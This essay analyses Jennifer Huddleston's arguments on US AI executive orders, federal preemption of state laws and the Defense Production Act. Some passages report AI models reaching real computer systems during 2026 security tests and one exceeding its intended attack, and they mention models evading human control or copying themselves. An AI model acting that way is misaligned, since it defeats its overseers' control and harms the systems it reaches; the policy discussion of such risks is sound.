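# Jennifer Huddleston on US executive orders about AI and the EU AI Act

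## Who Jennifer Huddleston is and the principles she argues from

Jennifer Huddleston is a senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. She writes about how American law should treat new technologies, and since 2023 much of her writing has been about artificial intelligence. She opposed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (an executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies). She has viewed President Trump's change of policy since January 2025 more favourably, and she treats European regulation, above all the EU AI Act of 2024, as a warning to the United States. She had expressed most of the ideas behind these judgments before Biden signed his order.

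Huddleston is a lawyer with a law degree from the University of Alabama and an undergraduate degree in political science from Wellesley College. According to her Cato Institute staff profile, *Jennifer Huddleston*, she is particularly interested in technology and the administrative state (the federal agencies that write and enforce rules under powers from Congress). The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists her other research subjects as judicial deference (how far courts accept an agency's own reading of the law), the liability of internet platforms, autonomous vehicles and data privacy.

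Before Cato, she was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. She then directed technology policy at the American Action Forum, a centre-right institute, and became policy counsel at NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Jennifer Huddleston*. NetChoice's members have an obvious stake in light regulation. Huddleston states in her Cato filings that they represent no party or special interest group. She also teaches as an adjunct professor at George Mason's law school, according to a later Silicon Flatirons profile. She was a research fellow at Cato when she testified against the Biden order in March 2024, and had become a senior fellow by 28 June, the date of *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2024), her remarks to the AI Task Force of the House of Representatives. In *Open Source AI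 May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026), published on 17 November, she argued that blocking competitive open-source models in the United States would hurt the country's AI industry abroad.

### Permission and precaution

Huddleston contrasts two ways of handling a technology whose effects are not yet known. Under a permissionless approach, firms may launch products without prior approval, and the law responds when someone shows a harm. Under a precautionary approach, developers must meet conditions or obtain approval before launch because harm might occur. In *Cato Institute* (2023), a July interview with the payments and commerce news site PYMNTS, she placed the United States on the permissionless side, where innovators offer their products and the market decides whether they succeed. She said the European Union tends to want some form of government permission first.

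She brought the same contrast to an event on EU and US AI policy that she hosted at Cato that September. In its description of the event, the Cato Institute put the European side more strongly, as an approach "that requires government approval first", but it also asked whether the United States was losing policy leadership by doing nothing. One of the speakers posted the agenda on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog devoted to keeping politicians away from the internet. The panel discussed the practical effects of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and whether the law should treat AI developers as "guilty until proven innocent" of certain risks.

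This contrast describes the two continents only roughly. American regulators approve drugs and aircraft designs before sale, and most products in Europe need no permit. Huddleston has described American health care and finance as highly regulated, and her permissionless tradition mainly concerns software and the internet. The contrast is more useful for showing who bears the burden of uncertainty. Under precaution, even the maker of a harmless product pays for tests and paperwork, while under the permissionless approach, the people hurt by a bad product bear the loss until the law addresses it.

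### The lesson she draws from the early internet

Huddleston's main evidence for the permissionless approach is the history of the early internet. She argues that American policymakers in the 1990s presumed the internet would be free of regulation unless someone proved regulation necessary, and that entrepreneurs and users then found benefits nobody could have fully predicted. She says Europe stifled its entrepreneurs with red tape.

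Huddleston has varied in how much she credits light-touch regulation for American success. In a November 2023 essay for the Cato Institute, she called it "critical" to that success. In *White House Overreach on AI*, her March 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, she said it had "helped enable" the country's global leadership. In a June post for the Cato Institute (2026), she called it "part of what created" the environment in which American firms came to lead.

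The June 2026 wording is the easiest to defend, because the evidence is a single historical case. The United States in the 1990s also had deep venture capital, a huge market in one language, leading research universities, and a network that the Defense Department had funded early on. Any of these could explain part of the gap with Europe, and comparing two regions cannot separate their effects. American firms also lead in pharmaceuticals, where they need federal approval before they can sell a drug. Light regulation may still matter more in software, where starting a company is cheap and products change constantly, but we can't tell how much from the internet's history alone.

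As part of the light-touch approach, Congress also wrote favourable conditions into law. A late-2025 Cato Institute post cites two statutes from the period as models: Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act.

Huddleston justifies reasoning from the internet to AI by calling both general-purpose technologies, with many uses across the economy, and by comparing a confident forecast about AI in 2026 to one about the internet in 1996. That is a fair reason for modesty about detailed rules written now, and equally about how harmless AI will turn out to be.

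### Rules for specific harms

Huddleston wants the law to address particular uses of AI because the technology has so many. She makes this argument most fully in *Comments Regarding AI Accountability Policy*, which she filed in June 2023 with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. She argues that if AI means any machine that can complete a task requiring human intelligence, a law on "AI" will cover customer-service chatbots, navigation apps and improvements to web search, and give the government a reason to intervene in a great many companies. She compares AI to a hammer, which can also do damage but isn't banned, and argues that the law should pursue the person who misuses the tool. A month later, she told PYMNTS that harm from the use of data may look different in agriculture than in education, and that regulation should focus on "specific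 … clear-cut harm".

Huddleston thinks licensing and a single AI regulator both fail this test. Licensing would presume an application harmful until its maker proved it safe, and she expects it to protect established firms from new competitors. She thinks a single regulator could not know enough about so many industries and would gain power over all of them. She prefers what she calls soft law, such as voluntary standards and best practices that companies, officials and other groups work out together. These can be adopted faster than a statute, which may be out of date by the time it passes. But a careless company can ignore a voluntary standard, and any remedy then depends on whether ordinary law covers the harm.

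She does accept rules in advance of harm for some applications, those that raise "catastrophic, irreversible, irreparable risks that are likely to occur". People who favour precaution usually weigh the size of a loss together with its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of an enormous disaster can justify expensive safeguards. Huddleston's wording would exclude that risk because it is unlikely. She showed no more alarm in her September 2026 post *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, where she argued for balancing risks without shutting down innovation. In June 2026, however, she had named cybersecurity as a concern that might need a specific response.

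### The four principles

In a November 2023 essay for the Cato Institute, Huddleston turned this outlook into four principles for policymakers: checking existing law first, avoiding a patchwork of state rules, improving AI literacy, and limiting the government's own use of data and AI. She reaffirmed all four in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a 300-page draft bill on AI.

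**Existing law.** Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and so is discrimination in lending or hiring. In her 2023 filing, Huddleston quotes Rohit Chopra, then head of the federal consumer finance regulator, as saying that companies remain legally responsible when they let a "black-box model" decide on loans. She would clarify the law where it has gaps. She would also look for old rules that block good uses of AI, and she suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes its rules for a supervised trial.

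The sharpest reply is an essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. It accuses companies of opposing AI-specific bills on the ground that general law is adequate, then telling courts, when someone sues under general law, that it was never meant for AI. Huddleston's willingness to clarify the law partly answers this charge, but it requires legislators to address AI specifically, and to do so before a court has left a harm without a remedy.

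Huddleston worries that a patchwork of state AI laws would prevent the same product from operating across the country. By her count, at least 25 states considered AI legislation in 2023. The Cato Institute put the total by late 2025 at more than 1,000 bills and more than 160 laws. She favors preemption, by which federal law displaces state law, but only for some state rules. Some American states stop their cities from banning home-sharing services such as Airbnb but let them keep their rules on rubbish and noise. She proposes the same division for AI, in which states could not ban or broadly regulate it but would decide how their own agencies use it. She returned to the subject in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* (2025), a filing for a Justice Department and White House inquiry into state laws that burden the national economy.

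The history of preemption partly supports her. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed how Congress has used preemption and found that differing state laws are not usually enough to justify it. The industry must also form a truly national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Developers who sell one model everywhere have a good claim to meet that condition, but it is harder to justify preempting a state's rules on how its own landlords or hospitals use AI. Carnegie also found that Congress rarely preempts state law without replacing it with a federal rule. Huddleston's 2023 text mostly fits that pattern because it ties preemption to a federal framework, but she would also preempt state law wherever else this is "necessary to prevent a disruptive patchwork".

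**AI literacy.** In 2023 Huddleston's answer to deepfakes and misinformation was AI literacy. She argues that people learned to judge photographs and video and will learn to judge AI-generated content too, so governments should teach and let norms develop. She cites a Florida law that requires social media lessons from grade six to grade twelve, and a similar step in California. By 2026 she was also proposing education as a response to labour market disruption, which is a much larger task. This principle has the least evidence behind it, because her 2023 essay names programmes but gives no results from them.

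Huddleston wants clear, firm limits on police use of AI and on government access to personal data, to protect civil liberties. She also wants agencies to adopt AI where it would improve public services. In 2023 she praised an executive order from Trump's first term for encouraging both.

These positions are common among American advocates of light regulation. At the same March 2024 hearing, Adam Thierer, testifying for the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, also urged Congress to build on existing powers sector by sector and to override conflicting state laws.

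### What an executive order can and cannot do

Huddleston also objects to making AI policy by presidential order, whatever the policy. In June 2023, four months before the Biden order, she wrote that an agency cannot declare its own authority over AI and must get it from Congress. Three years later, in her comments on the Obernolte–Trahan bill, she called White House orders "impermanent" and said that creating any policy framework for AI is Congress's job.

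The law supports her view that executive orders are impermanent. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has the force of law only if the president draws on a power from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Rik Sehgal, a lawyer for the Vermont legislature, writes in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a president can put anything in an order, but it must be a constitutional use of his authority to survive in court.

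The leading case dates from the Korean War, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. Courts still use the scale Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will.

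Many domestic orders therefore rely on a statute, such as the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic, and Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Courts decide whether a statute allows such uses. An order also cannot give the president powers that belong to Congress. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their help with immigration enforcement. Congress controls spending, and it had not authorized him to make the grants conditional on that help.

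An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but any successor can revoke it with a signature. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. Congress can make a policy harder to undo by writing it into a statute.

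The American and European measures at issue in Huddleston's work on AI, by date, are:

- **2018:** the GDPR begins to apply.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs his order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, as Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Some thoughts on the US' Executive Order*, records.
- **2024:** the EU adopts the AI Act.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the Biden order.
- **July 2025:** Trump releases his AI Action Plan, which Huddleston discussed the next month on the Cato Podcast's *From Risk to Innovation* (2025). He also signs an order on ideological bias in federal AI, which appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
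- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order on state AI laws, the subject of Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, which Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) covers. Huddleston appears to have published no comment on it.
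- **2026:** the EU amends the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

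## Her case against Biden's 2023 executive order

President Biden signed his AI order, Executive Order 14110, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Huddleston set out her objections most fully in testimony to a House Oversight subcommittee on 21 March 2024. She made two independent claims, that the order moved American technology policy towards precaution and that it took over work that belonged to Congress.

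### What Biden ordered

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, is 36 pages long. It opens with eight principles on subjects including safety, civil rights, competition and the government's own use of AI. Most of the rest assigns tasks to federal agencies, many with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red teaming, which is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how financial institutions should manage AI's cybersecurity risks. The White House science office had 180 days to design a scheme for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund life-science research then had to require their grant recipients to buy from suppliers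 that followed it.

Few provisions put a duty directly on private companies. In the most important, section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception.

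A company had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that training from attack. It had to report who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests and what it had done to meet safety objectives. Until Commerce defined its own technical conditions, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations;
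- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any group of machines in one data centre, linked by fast networks, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster at the third threshold, running at full capacity, would take about twelve days to carry out the 10^26 operations in the first. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because a much smaller model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen.

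Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for rules on cloud companies. American providers would have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

### A signal to innovators

Huddleston began with uses of AI that were common before ChatGPT, such as detecting credit card fraud and completing sentences in emails. She added that AI was helping to fight wildfires and enabling stroke victims to speak again. She feared that a rush to prevent the worst cases would "regulate away the benign and beneficial applications", including some that nobody had imagined yet. She also cited an estimate that AI could add 1.5 percent a year to productivity and $7 trillion to global GDP over a decade. Her footnote points to an article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who attribute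 the numbers to Goldman Sachs and introduce them as "optimistic forecasts".

Huddleston argued that the order sent innovators and consumers a negative signal. In her view, Biden had directed so much administrative effort at AI that he was laying the groundwork for regulation. Even where he left a decision to an agency, he nudged it to "do something."

The order's text supports Huddleston's claim that it nudged agencies toward regulating AI rather than waiting to see how it developed. In section 4.3, Biden told officials to turn AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, into requirements "through regulatory or other appropriate action". He could not command the independent regulatory agencies in the same way, so he encouraged them to consider doing the same. In section 4.4, he asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the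 training, release and use of models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

Huddleston contrasted the order with earlier presidents' policies, quoting Trump's 2019 order on AI, which aimed to "reduce barriers" to the technology while protecting civil liberties and national security, and a 2016 Obama administration report, which called AI a valuable tool for improving the world. The difference in tone is smaller than she suggests. In the Obama passage, AI brings those benefits only "as long as" industry, civil society and government work together, partly to manage the risks. Biden also wrote of AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and he devoted one of his eight principles to innovation, competition and attracting foreign talent. The larger change was that Biden ordered AI developers to report on their models, which neither Obama nor Trump in his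 first term had done.

That requirement hardly affected the products in her opening examples, since a bank's fraud detector or an email program's autocomplete needs far fewer than 10^26 operations. Agencies might still have written new rules for such products, because Biden named health care, finance, housing and several other fields where AI's mistakes could be especially harmful. Huddleston's worry about ordinary applications therefore rests on what the agencies might have done later.

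### Congress and the Defense Production Act

Her constitutional argument was also meant to persuade people who supported the policy. Huddleston argued that Biden had claimed significant regulatory power while Congress was still debating how to govern AI, including which powers to delegate to agencies. In her view, Congress finds it hard to recover a power once a president has taken it, and a later president may use that power for ends its first supporters dislike. Members of Congress had introduced numerous bills, and it sometimes seemed to her that almost every committee had held a hearing on AI, so she did not accept that Biden had acted because Congress was inattentive.

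The order's claim of power ended when Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but Congress had no part in that decision. Later events have supported her warning about future presidents. In June 2026, the Trump administration placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company suspended access for all users. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) cited the episode in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* and asked Congress to clarify the limits of the executive's existing powers over AI. The controls did not derive from the Biden order, but they were the kind of sudden executive decision she had warned about in 2024, one that changed which AI products people could use.

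Huddleston's "most notable example" of overreach was Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. She argued that the law was meant for national security crises, that Biden was not responding to one, and that his use fell "well beyond the typical uses". She cited "The Use and Abuse of the Defense Production Act", an article by Gary Schmitt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that appeared four days after Biden signed the order.

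The statute covers more than wartime production. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and section 705 lets the president collect information from companies to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has long used that power to survey defence suppliers in peacetime. Biden ordered the reports to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. This wording similarly treats AI as a supply the military might run short of.

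Huddleston has the better argument about how the Act is typically used. The government can learn what it could buy in a war by surveying firms that make submarine parts. A standing duty to hand over safety tests of a commercial product is closer to supervision of that product, even if some of the findings concern national security. It is harder to say whether the duty was also unlawful. If the Act covered these reports, Biden's authority was strong on Justice Jackson's scale. An opponent could have cited *West Virginia v. EPA*, the 2022 case in which the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. That rule would have been hard to apply to a paperwork duty for a handful of large companies. No court had decided whether the duty was lawful when Trump revoked the order.

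### Who ran the tests

Huddleston told the subcommittee that developers of AI products "deemed high risk" had to notify the government and "submit to government run 'red teaming'". She was broadly right about the notification requirement, but the government did not run the tests.

Under section 4.2, companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". The government would write the guidance and read the results, and the companies would do the testing. Section 4.1 likewise asked NIST for guidelines that "enable developers of AI" to conduct the tests. Until the guidance was ready, a company had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The dangers were that a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find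 and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

It is less clear what the order required after NIST finished its guidance. A cautious lawyer might have concluded that Commerce expected every covered company to run tests in line with it. Under that reading, the duty to report would be close to a duty to test, but companies would still run the tests themselves. Biden also asked the Energy Department to build its own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI. Section 4.1 told the department to consult private laboratories on this work but gave it no power to demand a company's model.

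Her description also matters for the broader charge that Biden had adopted a "permissioned approach", because Section 4.2 contained no approval step. Under that section, a company could report alarming results and release the model the next day. The reporting duty began even before training, so it was more than software companies face under the light-touch tradition. But it still left developers much freer than they would be if they had to wait for the government's approval.

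### The case for requiring reports

A supporter of the order can make a good case from that difference. The government cannot learn from public sources what a company's private tests have found, or how well the company protects its model weights from theft. A developer that finds its model is good at designing pathogens has commercial reasons not to disclose it. Reports would give officials time to warn hospitals, strengthen networks or ask Congress for new powers before others had a similar model. Biden's stated reason for acting was the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing".

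The duty also reached very few firms. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest openly available model, and reported that training had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the general threshold. When Commerce proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule that September, it expected at most 15 companies to cross the thresholds. Start-ups building products on other firms' models would not have been among them.

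Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, make a more general argument for this side. In their essay *Radical Optionality*, they accept that some safety measures hinder innovation and that some forms of deregulation are risky. But they think policymakers only sometimes have to choose between security and innovation. Collecting test results that a company already holds, for example, would plausibly do little to hinder innovation.

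Huddleston's best reply is that such a duty could lead to more regulation. Section 4.2 required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, so officials could have widened the duty without going back to Congress. Even a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. Once the government holds worrying test results, it will come under pressure to act on them. These are reasons for Congress to write the limits into a statute, but they do less to show that the original duty was a heavy burden.

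Supporters can also point out that Congress's bills and hearings had produced no law on the safety of advanced models. Huddleston treats that activity as proof that Congress was doing its job, but for someone worried about the next model, a hearing can't replace a report. She has to answer that Congress may decide to pass nothing, and that a president may not take its hesitation as permission to act. That is a respectable constitutional position, though it leaves the public exposed to the risk while Congress decides.

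### What the order did before Trump revoked it

The order was in force for less than fifteen months. In January 2024, the Biden White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the Commerce Department, including on their safety tests. NIST published its guidance on the risks of generative AI that July. In September, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the developers' reports quarterly, but it never completed the rule.

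Federal evaluators did test some models. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST shortly after Biden signed the order, and in August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. This testing came closest to the "government run" red teaming Huddleston had described, and the companies took part voluntarily.

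There is little sign that AI development slowed in this period. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released more capable models in 2024, and private investment in American AI companies rose. Huddleston spoke less than five months after the signing, and her written statement names no company that had delayed or dropped a product because of the order. But the leading developers are the firms best able to afford lawyers, and their release dates would not show whether an investor had avoided a medical AI start-up for fear of new rules. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the order. The evidence rules out a dramatic slowdown among the leading developers, but the order may have had a smaller effect elsewhere.

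### Catastrophic risk and the evidence of 2026

The argument over the Defense Production Act depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Huddleston published *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* on 14 September 2026, when people inside the industry were raising alarm, and wrote that "we've found better solutions to the concerns". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the alarm to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

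Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and nobody has a method for checking it. Others share Huddleston's doubts about extinction but draw different conclusions about other dangers. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy and says that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks. Franzen is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people.

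Section 4.2 did not depend on a forecast of extinction either, because it asked for reports on narrower dangers. By 2026 there was evidence about several of them, and the clearest concerned software flaws. When Anthropic tested its Mythos model, it found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers, according to The Conway Daily Sun, and the company voluntarily postponed the release. By early May, the Trump administration was considering having the government review the safety of powerful models before approving their release, which would have gone well beyond Biden's reporting duty.

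That summer also brought evidence about control, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. Senator Bernie Sanders cited these incidents in a call to pause AI development, and Huddleston's colleague Juan Londoño responded in August with *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026). He blames human error for the Anthropic and Meta cases, because the testers had accidentally given the models internet access. He considers the OpenAI case more serious. It involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's model carried out a more complex attack than its testers had intended, exploiting weaknesses they had thought were out of its reach. Londoño writes that the potential for loss of control "should be taken seriously", and he wants better test environments. He opposes a pause because it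 would let attackers catch up with defenders.

The evidence on biology is more mixed. Sanders had also cited a Stanford team that used AI to help synthesise new viruses. Londoño replies that these viruses attack bacteria and could treat infections that resist existing drugs. He is right about the benefit, but the result also means that AI can help design working viruses. Officials therefore have reason to want to know what the biological models can do, and a reporting requirement would not have stopped the Stanford work.

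This evidence suggests that Biden's officials picked sensible subjects for the reports, though it doesn't prove that the country faced an emergency in October 2023, when the models on sale could do far less. An early warning system has to exist before the danger does. Londoño, writing in the Washington Examiner, raises a fair objection to going further. More powerful models will inevitably bring more risks, Londoño argues, and a government that responds to every advance with panic and heavier regulation hardly has a policy.

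The events of 2026 also give Huddleston some support on voluntary action. Anthropic held back Mythos without being ordered to, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accounts of the summer's incidents. But in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement the digital rights group Fight for the Future issued the same day as Huddleston's article, its director, Evan Greer, argues that the industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself and calls for strict regulation. Greer's distrust is hard to answer from the public record, because under voluntary disclosure companies choose which incidents to reveal. Mandatory reports might have shown how many other incidents there were, if the companies had looked for them and reported honestly.

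## Her view of Trump's reversal, the AI Action Plan and later orders

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, in a general order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda (law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). Huddleston appears to have published no statement on the revocation. Her clearest written judgment of Trump's change of course came eleven months later, in a post about his order against state AI laws.

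The revocation ended the reporting duty for developers of the largest models, but much of the other work survived. Agencies had already finished most of the reports and recommendations Biden had asked for. Shaundra Watson, a software industry lobbyist, said in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that these would probably stand unless agencies replaced them.

On 23 January Trump signed a replacement order. He told officials to identify agency actions under the Biden order that conflicted with a new policy of American "dominance" in AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Lawyers at Winston & Strawn warned in *Assessing the Impact of President Trump's Rescinding of Biden's 2023 Executive Order* (2025) that the two orders left much uncertainty about the future of Biden's measures.

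Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the work under Biden had been "largely in line" with Trump's own first-term priorities, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. Huddleston had quoted Trump's 2019 order to argue the opposite. Givens is right about the government's own use of AI, which both presidents encouraged, but Biden introduced the reporting duty.

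### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 proposed federal actions, several of them about regulation. Under the plan, the White House science office would ask the public which federal rules hold AI back. Pozza reports in *Advancing AI Action Plan, OSTP Seeks Comment on Regulatory Barriers* that it did so that September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would review investigations it had opened under Biden for theories of liability that burden AI. Agencies would consider a state's regulatory climate before awarding AI funding. The government would buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "ideological bias".

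Other parts of the plan resemble Biden's policy. Federal evaluators would keep testing advanced models for national security risks, and federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Anna Gressel, a lawyer speaking in Paul, Weiss' *Unpacking America's AI Action Plan*, found "more continuity than it might seem on the surface", especially on standards and evaluation.

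Huddleston discussed the plan on the Cato Podcast on 12 August with Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy research fellow at Cato. Cato released the episode without a transcript, and she seems to have written no assessment of the plan. Several of its proposals match what she asked for in 2023. She wanted officials to look for old rules that block good uses of AI, and the plan begins with such a review. She also recommended regulatory sandboxes and AI education, and the plan includes both. She was therefore probably sympathetic to the plan in general, but these matches don't show what she thought of its funding or procurement provisions.

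Mittelsteadt commented on those provisions in a statement the Cato Institute issued the day the plan came out. He praised the review of federal rules and the support for open-source models. He called the use of government purchasing to shape a model's ideology the plan's "biggest error", partly because foreign customers would not want models shaped by another government's whims. He also criticised the plan for trying to use AI grants to recreate a failed moratorium on state AI laws. He expected the funding to be too small to change what states did, so the main effect would be worse decisions about grants.

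### The December 2025 order on state laws

That moratorium had failed three weeks before the plan appeared. The House had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried and failed to add similar language to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an order on state AI laws.

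A president cannot cancel a state law. As Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order* (2025) explains, only Congress can displace state law with federal law, so Trump gave instructions to federal agencies instead:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and withhold certain broadband money from states that had them. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* puts the sum at about $21 billion.
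- The FTC was to issue a policy statement on when federal law overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

A post for the Cato Institute called the order "a positive step". The copy in circulation has no byline, but its author mentions writing a 2019 Federalist Society paper on state privacy laws with Ian Adams, whose co-author was Huddleston. She welcomed the order because it recognised how disruptive a patchwork of state rules could be and how many AI questions belong at the federal level. She also thought it might revive the use of the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states, to limit state technology laws that have effects beyond the state's borders.

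Her reservations were about method. She wrote that an order lacks "the lasting power of legislation", and that the next president, or Trump if he changed his mind, could revoke it. She also had "specific uncertainties and concerns" about the instructions to the FTC and had set them out in a thread on X.

Other lawyers have explained why those instructions are doubtful. They rest on the theory that if a state makes a developer change an accurate answer, for example to avoid a discriminatory result, the developer is arguably deceiving its users, and the state law then conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Jung (2026), of TechFreedom, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, doubts in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the FTC can go far with this theory. Congress put no general preemption clause in the FTC Act, and a policy statement does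 not bind courts. The instructions also raise a question about the FTC's independence, since presidents used to avoid ordering particular results from it, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The Commerce Clause argument also has problems. Thomas Jipping and John Malcolm, two conservative lawyers, point out in The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* that the doctrine mainly targets states that favour their own businesses over outsiders. State AI laws generally treat both alike. In the 2023 case they cite, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. Huddleston wrote only of a "potential" revival, and after that ruling the courts would have to substantially change direction for one to happen.

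### Whether she held both presidents to one standard

Huddleston had faulted Biden for claiming power while Congress was still debating AI. Trump signed his December order after Congress had debated the matter and twice declined to act. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), the second refusal led the administration "to pursue executive action rather than continue to wait for Congress". That is close to what she had accused Biden of, so critics can fairly ask why she welcomed the order.

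The usual reply is that removing or preventing regulation differs from imposing it. Huddleston came close to saying this in her December post, where she called it a "positive sign" that an order now targeted disruptive AI policy rather than the technology. The reply is strong when applied to the revocation. Biden had created the reporting duty by order, so Trump could end it by order, and this left the presidency with less power over AI companies. The reply also applies to the review of federal rules, because an agency that wants to repeal a regulation must normally propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court.

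Much of the December order also passes the test. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the order "does not preempt any state laws". If the Justice Department sues a state, a judge decides the case, and a list of onerous laws has no binding force. Biden's reporting requirement, by contrast, imposed a legal duty on private companies without first going through a court or Congress.

The reply fails when it comes to money. A state that loses broadband funds because of its AI law is under federal pressure, even if the aim is less regulation. Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 to extend internet access and attached no condition about AI. The moratorium that the Senate struck out in July 2025 was also tied to broadband money, so Trump was trying to use a power that senators had just refused to provide. Courts take such refusals into account, as several justices did in the 1952 steel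 case, where Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power five years earlier. The 2018 ruling on sanctuary cities is a closer precedent, because it also involved a president trying to add his own condition to grants.

Trump limited the broadband condition to what federal law allows, so its legality depends on how much discretion Congress gave the Commerce Department. But he also told other agencies to look for conditions they could attach to their discretionary grants. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this could put billions more dollars at risk. Huddleston argued in 2024 that a president should not take a power Congress is still deciding whether to grant. That argument applies to these conditions at least as strongly as it did to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act.

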